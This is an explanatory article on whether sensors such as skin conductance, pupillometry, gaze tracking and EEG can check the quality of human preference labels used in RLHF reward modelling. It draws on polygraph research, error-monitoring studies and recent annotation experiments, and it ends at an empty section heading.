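# Can physiological signals validate human feedback labels for reward learning?

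## What a preference label is, how it goes wrong, and what sensors record

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' output. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label, and developers collect many thousands of them. Some labels are careless, mistaken or dishonest, but developers can't tell which from the recorded choice alone. Could a sensor, such as an electrode on the annotator's finger or a camera pointed at their eyes, show developers which labels to trust?

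### From two answers to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers collect preference labels. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one answer over another on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a binary choice before training. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one shown, so both may be wrong.

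Developers use the labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. They then train the AI system to produce answers with a high reward, so whatever the reward model has picked up from bad labels carries over into the system. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

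$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Fitting means adjusting the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A, the better one, warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist for an alternative. Answer B confidently says that ibuprofen is fine if taken with food. If nine of ten annotators choose A, the formula gives A a lead of ln(9/1), or 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% probability that an annotator prefers A. If one of those nine then presses the wrong key, the count becomes eight to two and the fitted lead drops by more than a third, to ln(8/2),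 or 1.39.

It has this much effect because a label moves the rewards in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave it. At a lead of 2.20, the model gives A a probability of about 90%, so a label for A raises the lead with a weight of 0.1 and a label for B lowers it with a weight of 0.9. Most real pairs get one label rather than ten, and the reward model generalizes across similar pairs, but the same calculation applies to each label.

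Some disagreement belongs in the data, though, because the model learns from split votes that two answers are close in quality. If a filter deleted the one original vote for B because it looked odd, A's fitted lead would grow without limit. Noise that affects every choice shrinks the fitted lead instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a simulated annotator whose noise doubles. The annotator's accuracy on one pair falls from 90% to 75%, as though the answers were half as far apart in quality.

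In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the effect of flipped labels on a real dataset of 160,800 conversation pairs published by the AI company Anthropic. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The average score lead of chosen over rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Developers' standard check is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks as the annotators did. With a tenth of the labels swapped, that share fell by only 0.9 of a percentage point.

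Which pairs Wu swapped also mattered. Swapping the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is the reverse of what the single-pair arithmetic implies. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls.

### Five ways for a label to be bad

Suppose that on the warfarin question, the annotator means to choose A but presses the key for B. This is a *slip*. The label is wrong because it doesn't match what she intended a second earlier, and she would correct it at once if someone showed it to her.

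A *careless label* comes from an annotator who clicks after three seconds without reading either answer, or who pastes both into a chatbot and copies its choice. Such a label is careless because of how it was made, and it may still be right. If a fifth of all labels are coin tosses, only about a tenth of all labels are wrong, since a coin toss picks the right answer half the time.

In an *honest mistake*, the annotator reads both answers carefully, finds B more confident, and believes it. Only someone who knows about warfarin can tell that she is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions this hazard: a labeler may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. Honest mistakes also include cases where annotators interpret the instructions differently from their employer. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026)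 points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. An annotator who takes it to mean reassuring could choose B every time without contradicting herself.

An annotator has an *unsettled preference* when she has no stable opinion about which answer is better. If both answers warn against ibuprofen, one in two lines and the other in six kindly paragraphs, she may prefer the short one on Monday and the long one on Thursday. Neither label misreports her opinion, because she doesn't have a stable one. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no view and answer just to complete the task from people who form a view on the spot from whatever catches their attention. They would exclude or downweight labels from the first group, and change how developers ask the second group.

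An experiment by Wu suggests that people can hold such choices loosely. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers. On four of each person's twenty trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked for their reasons. They raised no objection in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Because they saw only one answer at this stage, the experiment was partly a test of memory. Wu also cites pupil measurements from other research which suggest that some people notice such a swap but say nothing. Wu adds that annotation platforms would miss this because they record choices but not bodily signals.

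Finally, the annotator may know that B is dangerous and choose it anyway. She may have a grudge, want to corrupt the model, or guess that the client likes upbeat answers. In an *insincere label*, the annotator deliberately departs from her own judgment. Such a label can still be correct. For example, an annotator who privately trusts ibuprofen may choose A because she expects the reviewers to prefer it. A perfect lie detector would flag her label, and discarding it would remove a correct label from the reward model's training data.

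So "bad label" means something different in each case, which complicates any test of a sensor because researchers need an independent way to know which labels were bad. They can find slips by asking again a moment later, honest mistakes by consulting a physician, and unsettled preferences by repeating the question after a week. They can catch some carelessness by recording the screen. To identify insincere labels, they have little besides confessions or experiments in which they instruct people to lie. A sensor that does well against one of these standards might be worthless against another.

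Simulations tend to blur the difference between slips and honest mistakes. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the standard protocol is to swap the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs, drawn at random. This imitates slips fairly well but not honest mistakes, which are likely to cluster on the same kinds of question.

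### What the sensors record

| Signal | What it physically measures | How fast it responds | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How easily a weak current passes across the skin of the hand, which rises with sweating | Begins about 1–5 seconds after the event | Electrodes on the skin; no laboratory strictly needed |
| Heart rate | The heart's electrical signal, or the pulse of blood under an optical sensor | Over several beats | Chest electrodes, or a clip or wristband |
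| Breathing | Expansion of the chest | Over one or more breaths | Chest belt or electrodes |
| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | Light: from 0.2 seconds; surprise: peak near 0.5; effort or arousal: about 1 second or later | Infrared eye tracker and controlled lighting |
| Gaze | Where on the screen the eyes point | Almost at once | Webcam for which answer; laboratory tracker for which word |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical activity of the brain, at the scalp | Milliseconds | Headset or cap; a clean recording needs a laboratory |
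| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Oxygen in the blood of the outer cortex, by light shone through the scalp | Begins after 1–2 seconds, peaks at 4–8 | Portable but specialised headgear |
| Facial expression | Movement of the facial muscles | Within about a second | Webcam |

None of these signals measures honesty, confidence or attention directly. Skin conductance changes with sweat gland activity, which the sympathetic nervous system controls as part of the body's general arousal. According to *Autonomic Nervous System Responses During Perception of Masked Speech*, a response does not occur on every trial, and its size depends on how novel, significant or emotionally intense the event is, whether pleasant or unpleasant. An annotator who reacts strongly to answer B might be lying, or might be reacting to the topic because their father takes warfarin.

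The delay between a stimulus and the response is a further difficulty. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* puts the onset at about one second. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement* found an average of 2.87 seconds in viewers who saw a grey screen change to a video, which gave the researchers a clear starting point. Reading has no starting point as clear for each part of a text, because people read at different speeds. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* describes having readers uncover a text one segment at a time, so that the researcher knows when they reached each part.

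*Multimodal Sensing and Digital Biomarkers in Virtual Reality-Based Cognitive Rehabilitation* points out that a rise in heart rate or skin conductance can reflect mental workload, anxiety, novelty, movement or discomfort. Heart rate also rises on the in-breath and falls on the out-breath, so recording breathing too helps researchers interpret it.

The pupil responds faster but is easily disturbed. Mathôt and Vilotijević (2022), in *Methods in cognitive pupillometry*, identify light as the main influence on pupil size, but eye movements also constrict the pupil and key presses dilate it. They recommend that participants do nothing for two or three seconds after the stimulus and respond only afterwards. Ordinary annotation doesn't meet these conditions, because annotators move their eyes across paragraphs of text and click as soon as they decide.

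Gaze is the only signal in the table that an annotator working from home could plausibly supply in useful form. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026), in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, report that WebGazer, a program that tracks gaze in a web browser, has an average error of 4.17 degrees. That is more than twelve letters in ordinary type, compared with about half a degree, or 1.4 letters, for a laboratory tracker. Researchers using WebGazer have mostly succeeded when they needed to know only which half or quarter of the screen a person was looking at. A webcam might therefore show that an annotator never looked at answer A, but not that she skipped the word "warfarin".

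Opinions differ on how practical brain recording would be. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that adding EEG to an annotation session should raise the cost only marginally. del Rosario-Gilabert, García-Miquel and Vigué-Guix (2026), in *From zero to lab*, recommend electrical grounding, conductive shielding and distance from sources of interference such as Wi-Fi routers and mobile phones. Both can be right, since a cheap headset will produce a recording and the shielded room makes it clean. fNIRS is slower. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* reports that a task must last 10 to 30 seconds to produce a robust response, and that fNIRS reaches about 1.5 centimetres below the surface. Heartbeat and breathing also contaminate the signal.

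### How to score a sensor

Suppose a sensor gives each of ten labels a suspicion score, and the developers flag every label that scores above 70. An independent check then shows which labels were bad.

| Label | Score | Flagged | Really bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 84 | yes | no |
| 3 | 77 | yes | no |
| 4 | 66 | no | no |
| 5 | 58 | no | yes |
| 6 | 51 | no | no |
| 7 | 44 | no | no |
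| 8 | 37 | no | no |
| 9 | 25 | no | no |
| 10 | 12 | no | no |

Two of the ten labels are bad, so the *base rate* is 20%. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad labels that the sensor flags, here one of two, or 50%. *Specificity* is the share of good labels that it does not flag, here six of eight, or 75%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged labels that are bad, here one of three, or 33%.

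All of these except the base rate depend on where the developers set the threshold. If they lower it to 55, they catch both bad labels but also flag three good ones. The *accuracy index*, which statisticians call the area under the curve, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked bad label scores higher than a randomly picked good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has sixteen possible pairs of a bad label and a good one. Label 1 outscores all eight good labels and label 5 outscores five of them, so the index is 13/16, or 0.81. Even with this index, two of the three flags at the original threshold were false, and a larger share would be false if the base rate were lower.

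### Replacing, weighting or vetoing

Engineers can put a bodily signal to three different uses in reward learning.

Most existing work uses the signal in place of the label. The usual candidate is the error-related potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity shortly after a person notices their own or someone else's error. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this response is useful because it is automatic, so a person can give feedback without stopping to do so. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used EEG recordings from twelve people to add such a signal to a robot's reward. Training went faster with nearly all of them, including some whose signals the software decoded only moderately well. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*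 (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a user's satisfaction from EEG and uses the estimate to steer an image generator. Neither of the last two studies uses the signal to test whether a stated preference is sound.

Validating a label, in the proper sense, means *weighting* it or *vetoing* it. In the earlier example, ten annotators cast eight votes for A and two for B, and one of the votes for B was a slip, so the fitted lead was 1.39 instead of 2.20. If the sensor picks out the slip and the developers count it at half weight, the lead rises to ln(8/1.5), or 1.67. If they veto it, the lead rises to ln(8/1), or 2.08. But if the sensor picks out a sound vote for A and they veto that, the lead falls to ln(7/2), or 1.25, and the developers would have done better without the sensor. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* proposes weighting ratings by brain signals of confidence, as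 one option among several, but does not test the idea.

Replacing a label also requires different things from a signal than weighting or vetoing one. A signal that replaces the label must show which answer the person prefers. Skin conductance can't do this, because it rises for both pleasant and unpleasant things. A signal used to weight or veto a label only has to show how far to trust a choice the annotator has already made. That looks easier, but a veto needs to be more accurate. A robot receives feedback over many steps, so random decoding errors tend to cancel out, which may be why moderately accurate decoding was enough there. A veto removes a single label, often the only one its pair of answers will get. Its errors also may not be random. If questions about bleeding make annotators tense, a system that treats tension as a sign of unreliability will remove labels on those questions,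 and the reward model will learn least about the cases where the patient has most at stake.

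## Why a wrong label might or might not show in the body

A sensor can detect a wrong label only if giving it affects the annotator's body differently from giving a right one. Suppose she knows that answer A, which warns about warfarin and ibuprofen, is better, but she chooses B anyway. For her skin conductance to reveal this, choosing B has to put her in a particular mental state, that state has to make her sweat, and nothing else in the session can have the same effect. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a US scientific advisory body, describes much the same chain for the polygraph, which records skin conductance, blood pressure and breathing while an examiner asks questions. Psychologists have proposed several ways that lying could affect the body.

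### What lying is supposed to do

The oldest proposal is that a liar's body reacts when he lies because he fears being punished if caught, and that it reacts more strongly when the punishment is worse. But an innocent suspect who expects the examiner to disbelieve him also has reason to be afraid. In annotation, honest workers may even be more afraid than insincere ones. An insincere annotator risks almost nothing on any single label, while an honest one who worries about losing her job over a low agreement score may be tense all day.

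Another proposed cause is conflict between most people's lifelong habit of answering straightforwardly and a motive to deny the truth. In this theory, the two tendencies together produce a larger reaction than either would alone. The National Research Council notes that this is hard to reconcile with experiments in which people show the reaction without answering at all. An honest annotator can also feel conflicted when choosing between two good answers to one prompt.

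A third group of theories concerns mental effort. Walczyk, Igou and colleagues review several in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (2013). In their own model, a question brings the truth to mind automatically. The liar then decides to lie, holds back the true answer and constructs a plausible false one. This takes effort, which may show as slower responses and wider pupils. Rehearsal removes much of this effort, because the liar only has to remember the prepared answer. Giving a false preference label takes even less effort, since the annotator has no story to construct and only two keys to choose between. If she has decided in advance to pick whichever answer is more upbeat, she doesn't have to work out which is better, so she may show less effort than an honest colleague.

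The best-supported mechanism is the *orienting response*, in which people and animals turn their attention to something new or personally significant, as a guest at a noisy party does on hearing her own name. Skin conductance rises, the pupils widen and the heart slows. This response has little to do with lying. A 1967 experiment, which the National Research Council describes, separated significance from deceit. Each participant picked a card from a set. In one condition, participants denied having picked any of the cards, so they lied only about their own. In another, they claimed to have picked every card, so they told the truth only about their own. Their own card stood out in the recordings in both conditions.

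*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) lists further evidence for orienting. For example, the reaction fades with repetition and is stronger when the significant item appears less often. Some findings fit orienting less well. The heart may stay slow for 15 seconds, whereas an orienting response should be over in about five, so part of the reaction may come from the effort of holding a response back.

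None of these mechanisms produces a response that only liars show. Even Raskin, who supports the polygraph, wrote that "no known physiological response or pattern of responses is unique to deception", as Ben-Shakhar quotes him in *A Critical Review of the Control Questions Test (CQT)*. In 2003 the National Research Council found no studies that tested the rival theories of the comparison question test against each other, and it called most polygraph research atheoretical. But it also concluded that basic science gives reason to expect some diagnostic value from the polygraph, at least with people who know little about it. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviews the later literature and concludes that the quality of the research had changed little and that the Council's conclusions still stood.

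Experiments in which people lie on instruction measure the test's sensitivity, which is how often liars react, but a developer needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of reactions that come from liars.

### Whether emotions have signatures of their own

Even without a physiological signature for lying, a sensor might be useful if it could distinguish guilt or fear from concentration, as some psychologists have hoped. Walczyk and colleagues cite Paul Ekman for the view that people find it hard to keep basic emotions from showing on their faces.

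In 1929 the physiologist Walter Cannon proposed that emotional emergencies set off one diffuse discharge of the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body to fight or flee. If he was right, fear and anger would produce very similar physiological signals. Later research didn't support the idea of a single discharge. The National Research Council reports that bodily measures usually correlate only weakly with one another, and that in some tasks heart rate and skin conductance move in opposite directions. Even during panic attacks, researchers have found sympathetic activity confined to particular regions of the body.

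Signals that vary independently can carry more information together than one general level of arousal, but their patterns aren't stable. According to the National Research Council, the same stressor can have profoundly different effects on different people and in different circumstances. Recording facial expressions doesn't resolve this ambiguity, since some studies have found that people with more expressive faces show weaker bodily responses.

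Comparing each annotator only with herself, as polygraph examiners do with the people they test, removes some of this variation but not all of it. Members of stigmatised groups tend to show cardiovascular signs of threat when others may hold negative stereotypes about them, and these signs typically appear during a task, not at rest. A resting baseline would therefore leave the difference in the data, and a filter might discard more of these annotators' labels. A missing response is also hard to interpret, because about a quarter of people show no skin conductance response, according to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019).

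### Looking for a comparison question

Polygraph examiners try to work around the lack of a specific physiological response to lying by comparing a person's reactions to different questions. In the comparison question test, as Ben-Shakhar describes it, the examiner first reads the case file, interviews the suspect, and reviews the wording of the questions with them. The examiner usually stages a rigged card trick to convince the suspect that the machine is accurate. The suspect is then attached to the sensors and answers relevant questions ("Did you break into Mr. Jones's apartment last Friday night?") and comparison questions about vague past misconduct ("Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?"). The examiner puts neutral questions between these and repeats the series three or four times.

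The reasoning is that almost everyone has stolen something, so an innocent suspect will lie or feel unsure about the comparison question and react to it more than to the question about the burglary, while a burglar will react more to the question about the burglary. In one common scoring method, the examiner gives each pair of questions a number from −3 to +3 on each measure, negative when the relevant question drew the larger reaction, and adds the numbers up. A total below −5 counts as deceptive and a total above +5 as truthful.

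Ben-Shakhar objects that the comparison question isn't a true control. A true control would match the relevant question in everything except the suspect's guilt, but any innocent suspect can see which question is about the crime and could send him to prison. He also points out that the method favours the dishonest. A habitual thief has more to hide on the comparison question, reacts to it more, and so looks more truthful about the burglary.

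For a preference label, the relevant question might be "Did you choose the answer you think is better?" A developer could pair it with the comparison question "Have you ever submitted a label without reading both answers?", which many annotators would deny and some would deny falsely. An annotator might lose her contract for admitting that she skipped reading, while a single label about ibuprofen matters little to her. Honest and insincere annotators might therefore both react more to the comparison question, and both would pass the test. But a conscientious annotator who has read everything has nothing to hide on the comparison question, so her small reaction to it could make her label look false.

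Some examiners use a *directed lie* instead, in which the suspect knowingly gives a false answer on request. A developer could ask the annotator to pick the worse answer on a practice pair and use her reaction as a sample of how she responds when insincere. But her motive would be wrong, because she is following instructions and has nothing to conceal. The material would also differ. If the practice pair is about pasta and the real one about internal bleeding, the two recordings will differ whether or not she is sincere. The only properly matched control is impossible, because the same annotator would have to judge the same pair for the first time both sincerely and insincerely.

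### Looking for an inside detail

The concealed information test has a sounder logic because it tests for recognition and doesn't try to detect lies. The examiner picks a detail that only someone involved in the crime would know and mixes it with equally plausible alternatives. If someone stole a ring, the items might be a necklace, an earring, a watch, a brooch and a ring. An innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the ring. If the examiner asks five such questions about different details, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the right item every time is

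$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{3125} \approx 0.0003$$

The calculation holds only if the right items mean nothing special to an innocent person. Matsuda and colleagues describe how police examiners in Japan, where the test is widely used, try to ensure this. Before the test, they show the suspect every item and ask whether any is a cause for concern, since a person who has just bought a watch may react to "watch". They then present the items 20 to 30 seconds apart, usually going through the list three to five times in different orders. With four to six items per list, one question takes 4 to 15 minutes.

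With a preference label, the developer doesn't know which answer the annotator privately thinks is better. The closest comparison is the *searching* version of the test, which Japanese police use when they don't know the hidden fact themselves. In an example from Matsuda and colleagues, a woman is missing, and the examiner names one city after another to see whether the suspect reacts differently to one of them. A developer could likewise show the annotator answers A and B again and see which draws the larger response.

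A physical reaction to an answer doesn't show that an annotator prefers it, because both answers mean something to her. An honest annotator might react to A because she likes it, or to B because its advice alarms her. Ben-Shakhar discusses a similar problem in police work, where innocent people learn details of a crime. In two studies, the test could not distinguish innocent participants who knew the details from guilty ones when it was given straight after a staged crime. Every annotator has this kind of knowledge, because she has just read both answers.

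Using only two items also makes a false match more likely. Chance alone gives the expected result half the time, so it would take twelve independent two-way questions to make a false match as unlikely as in the five-question test. Repeating a single pair twelve times would not work as well, because the orienting response fades with repetition. Matsuda and colleagues cite research in which twelve different questions discriminated much better than one question asked twelve times.

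The test would fit a few narrower problems. If annotators have secretly agreed to favour any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the developer has discovered the phrase, the developer could show it to each annotator along with four innocuous ones. Only the conspirators should react to it, but a positive result wouldn't show which of a conspirator's labels to remove. A developer could also test for carelessness by mixing a sentence from answer A with four that the annotator has never seen. She should recognise the sentence if she read A properly, so a lack of response would suggest that she didn't, though it would be quicker to ask her which sentence she remembers.

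### Noticing one's own mistake

Slips have a much better documented mechanism than lies. In *To err is autonomic*, Hajcak, McDonald and Simons had students press a left or right key according to the colour of some arrows, ignoring their direction. The students got 94% of the trials right. After an error, their skin conductance rose more and their hearts slowed more than after a correct press. They also took longer over the next trial, 490 milliseconds against 441 after equally fast correct responses. They received no feedback on their errors, so the reaction must have come from their own monitoring.

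Electrodes on the scalp pick up two error-related potentials. The *error-related negativity* peaks about 50 milliseconds after a wrong key press and comes from the medial frontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. The *error positivity* follows at 200 to 500 milliseconds and is strongest further back on the head. The pupil responds more slowly. In *Multimodal decoding of error processing in a virtual reality flight simulation*, it was widest about 600 milliseconds after an error began, and later when participants were actively steering. The timing is convenient for an annotation tool because a key press marks the exact moment to examine.

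In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested what each potential depends on. Participants had to identify the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters on either side, and they knew that responding to the side letters was always an error. On a third of trials the experimenters hid the middle letter, so participants who responded to the side letters could know they were wrong without knowing the correct response. The analysis covered the 21 participants who reliably noticed such errors. They reported 82% of these errors, and their recordings showed the error positivity but no error-related negativity. The researchers take this to mean that the negativity requires the brain to represent the correct response, while the positivity can arise from any evidence that something has gone wrong.

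An annotator who makes an honest mistake, such as trusting the confident answer about ibuprofen, believes B is correct, chooses B, and has no evidence against it. In *Error awareness and the insula*, Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) write that healthy people usually notice 90% or more of their errors in simple speeded tasks. But when people misunderstand the situation, they often make errors with high confidence and therefore miss them. Laboratory tasks can partly reproduce this kind of error. *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* describes a speeded inference task in which participants made many errors they didn't detect.

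According to *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, most researchers thought for about a decade that the brain could register an error the person never notices. They thought so because an influential experiment had found the error-related negativity to be equally large after noticed and unnoticed errors. Later results are mixed. In *Error Awareness Revisited*, Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger found that this potential did differ between noticed and unnoticed errors. In *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020) found no significant difference in the potential, but stronger brain activity in the theta band (4–8 cycles per second) after noticed errors.

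The dispute has limited bearing on annotation. Wessel's participants had to look away from a circle that appeared on a screen, so they had seen everything they needed to judge their own performance. An annotator who has never heard that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin lacks the information to judge her label, even unconsciously. At most, an unconscious error signal might help catch oversights, such as when an annotator knows about the interaction but doesn't connect it with the answer she is judging.

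Reactions outside the brain depend more clearly on noticing the error. Wessel and colleagues analysed 17 people and found that their hearts slowed only after noticed errors, and their pupils widened more after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. They also cite a study in which skin conductance rose after noticed errors, but this response was much weaker after unnoticed ones.

This makes slips the best case for sensors, but people vary a great deal in how many of their errors they notice. In *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, participants noticed 86% of their errors on average, but individuals ranged from 22% to 99%. An annotator who notices a slip can also report it, so an "undo" button would give a developer much the same information without electrodes. In the experiment by Dumsky and colleagues, the same 21 participants had a key for reporting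 errors. When the middle letter was visible, they reported 85% of their errors and wrongly reported only about 0.5% of their correct responses.

### Effort, doubt and inattention

Carelessness should show mainly as a lack of effort. Pupil size, heart rate and blood pressure rise when people do mental arithmetic or hold things in memory, and according to *What can ANS signals tell us about motor learning?*, these responses tend to grow with the difficulty of the task. An annotator who clicks without weighing the answers should show less pupil dilation than usual. Gaze is stronger evidence, because a small pupil response could also mean that the choice was easy. An annotator who never looked at an answer on the screen can't have judged it.

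Inattention may also weaken the signal that reveals slips. Klein and colleagues expect people who have disengaged from a task to notice fewer of their errors. They say this still needs testing, but cite one study in which monotony reduced the number of errors people noticed. Annotators do repetitive work for hours, so the sensor might miss more slips towards the end of a shift, when slips may well be more common.

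Signs of doubt are harder to interpret. Pupils may widen because a comparison is hard, but they also widen when people are surprised or notice an error. The link with errors also varies between tasks. In *A closer look at cognitive control*, pupils widened more on wrong answers than on right ones in two kinds of task but not in a third, perhaps because people were less likely to notice their errors in the third.

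Brain recordings have a similar problem. In the experiment by Dumsky and colleagues, participants sometimes guessed when the middle letter was hidden, then honestly marked the guess as "unsure". These guesses also produced an error positivity, about 60% as large as the one after errors they noticed (1.5 against 2.4 microvolts). An annotator who sincerely chooses between two nearly equal answers might produce the same weaker signal.

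The table gives the response these mechanisms predict for each fault. For comparison, the last row covers a good label on a difficult pair. Most of these predictions extend results from much simpler tasks, so they still need to be tested.

| Label | Error-related potentials (EEG) | Pupil | Skin conductance and heart rate | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Both potentials within half a second, if she notices | Widens, peaking at about 0.6 seconds or later | Conductance rises and heart slows, if she notices | Normal reading before the choice |
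| Careless label | Weak or absent | Little change, as with an easy pair | Little change | One or both answers barely read |
| Honest mistake | None | Same as for a correct label of equal difficulty | Same as for a correct label of equal difficulty | Normal reading, perhaps missing a key word |
| Unsettled preference | Perhaps a weak error positivity | Widens with effort | May rise with effort | May move back and forth between the answers |
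| Insincere label | Probably none, since she pressed the key she meant to | Widens if she has to suppress her real view; little change if she follows a fixed rule | Conductance rises if she fears being caught; otherwise little change | Normal, or brief if she follows a fixed rule |
| *Good label on a difficult pair* | Perhaps a weak error positivity | Widens with effort | May rise with effort | May move back and forth between the answers |

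An honest mistake involves no insincerity to detect, and a confident one may look like an easy, correct choice. But a difficult, sincere judgment can widen the pupils and raise skin conductance, which are also signs used to detect lies. If developers rejected labels based on those signs, they would keep the confident endorsement of ibuprofen and discard careful decisions between two close answers. If Wu is right about how much reward models learn from close calls, the discarded labels could be among the most useful in the dataset.

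## Experiments that recorded people while they judged AI outputs

Several research groups have recorded signals from the eyes, skin or brains of people judging AI outputs. Most wanted to predict which output a person would choose so that developers could learn preferences without asking, rather than to check labels people had already given.

### Skin conductance and reading time

*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's gaze and measured their skin conductance with two finger electrodes during a task close to ordinary annotation. It analysed data from 24 people, who each judged pairs of answers to 30 prompts. They read and rated one answer, did the same with the other, and then picked the better one. The answers came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had already ranked. For each prompt, the researchers took the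 two answers furthest apart in the ranking.

Skin conductance averaged 3.06 microsiemens for chosen answers and 3.05 for rejected ones, with a standard deviation of about 2. An average over a whole answer could hide a brief reaction to one alarming sentence. The gap between the highest and lowest readings would show such a reaction better. This gap was slightly larger for chosen answers (0.37 against 0.33), but those answers were also longer, which gave the readings more time to drift.

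Gaze did a little better. People spent longer per word on rejected answers, with an effect size (d) of 0.20. This means that the average difference within a pair was a fifth of the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in which the rejected answer took longer per word is

$$\Phi(0.20) \approx 0.58$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A developer who guessed that the more slowly read answer was the rejected one would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

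Even this small effect may not reflect what the readers preferred, because "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the original volunteers' labels. The readers' own choices matched those labels in only 58% of trials (the match with the earlier 58% is a coincidence), so in roughly two trials out of five they preferred the "rejected" answer. Agreement with the labels ranged from 42% to 70% across the eight groups of three people who read the same prompts.

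The difference in reading time may come from the texts rather than from readers' opinions of them. Chosen answers had more words, and people may skim long answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also ran the texts through software that predicts how long a typical reader will look at each word, without using any information about readers' opinions. The predicted times differed in the same direction, with a d of 0.12.

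Some researchers feed reward models gaze data that software predicts from the text alone. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report that this made a reward model more accurate in their earlier work. But predicted gaze can't help check a label, because the prediction is the same whether the annotator read answer A twice or never looked at it.

The disagreements between participants and volunteers could still be useful, since the gaze and skin conductance data are public. Someone could compare recordings from trials where a participant agreed with the volunteers to recordings from trials where she didn't. This would show whether the recordings differ when a label is unusual, but not who was right.

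### Gaze and confidence

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, came closer to asking which labels to trust. Thirty people each saw 60 prompts, each with two AI-generated images side by side. They picked the better image with an arrow key, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

In the last second before the key press, people's eyes moved towards the image they were about to choose. When they pressed the key, they were looking at it about 80% of the time. The position of the last look alone predicted the choice in 76% of trials. The other gaze measures predicted it in 68%, mainly because people looked at the chosen image longer and returned to it more often.

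Comparing an annotator's last look with her choice could help catch slips, since she may have pressed the wrong key if she was looking at the other image. But most mismatches probably have another cause, such as a final glance at the image she was about to reject. The last look failed to predict the choice in about a quarter of trials, and people who can take as long as they like are unlikely to press the wrong key that often.

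A gaze-based check would also need to be fitted to the task. People in this experiment looked slightly longer at the chosen image (2.30 seconds versus 2.13), while the OpenAssistant readers spent more time per word on the rejected answer.

The number of times people's eyes switched between the two images was the best predictor of confidence. It separated high-confidence choices from the rest with an accuracy index of 0.70. Response time alone reached 0.66, so the eye tracker added little. The switching did not only reflect slower responses, though, because people also switched more often per second when they were less sure (0.38 times a second at low confidence, 0.31 at high). The researchers tested the software on participants whose data they had not used to train it, so it should work about as well on other people doing the same task.

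Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that developers could give uncertain labels less weight, remove them, or send them for a second review. Participants reported low or medium confidence for an average of 32 of their 60 choices, so even a perfect filter would remove more than half the data, including the close comparisons that reward models may learn most from. A second review is safer because a label flagged by mistake would only take up the reviewer's time.

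It is also unclear why a developer would need an eye tracker for this, since the software learned to predict the participants' own confidence ratings, which a developer can collect with one extra key press. Gaze would be more valuable if the ratings were unreliable, but then they would also be a poor standard for training and testing the software. Some of the ratings may be unreliable. One participant reported high confidence in 59 of 60 choices, and the researchers left that person out of the analysis.

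Neither gaze nor a rating would catch an honest mistake that the annotator is confident about.

### Screening workers by webcam

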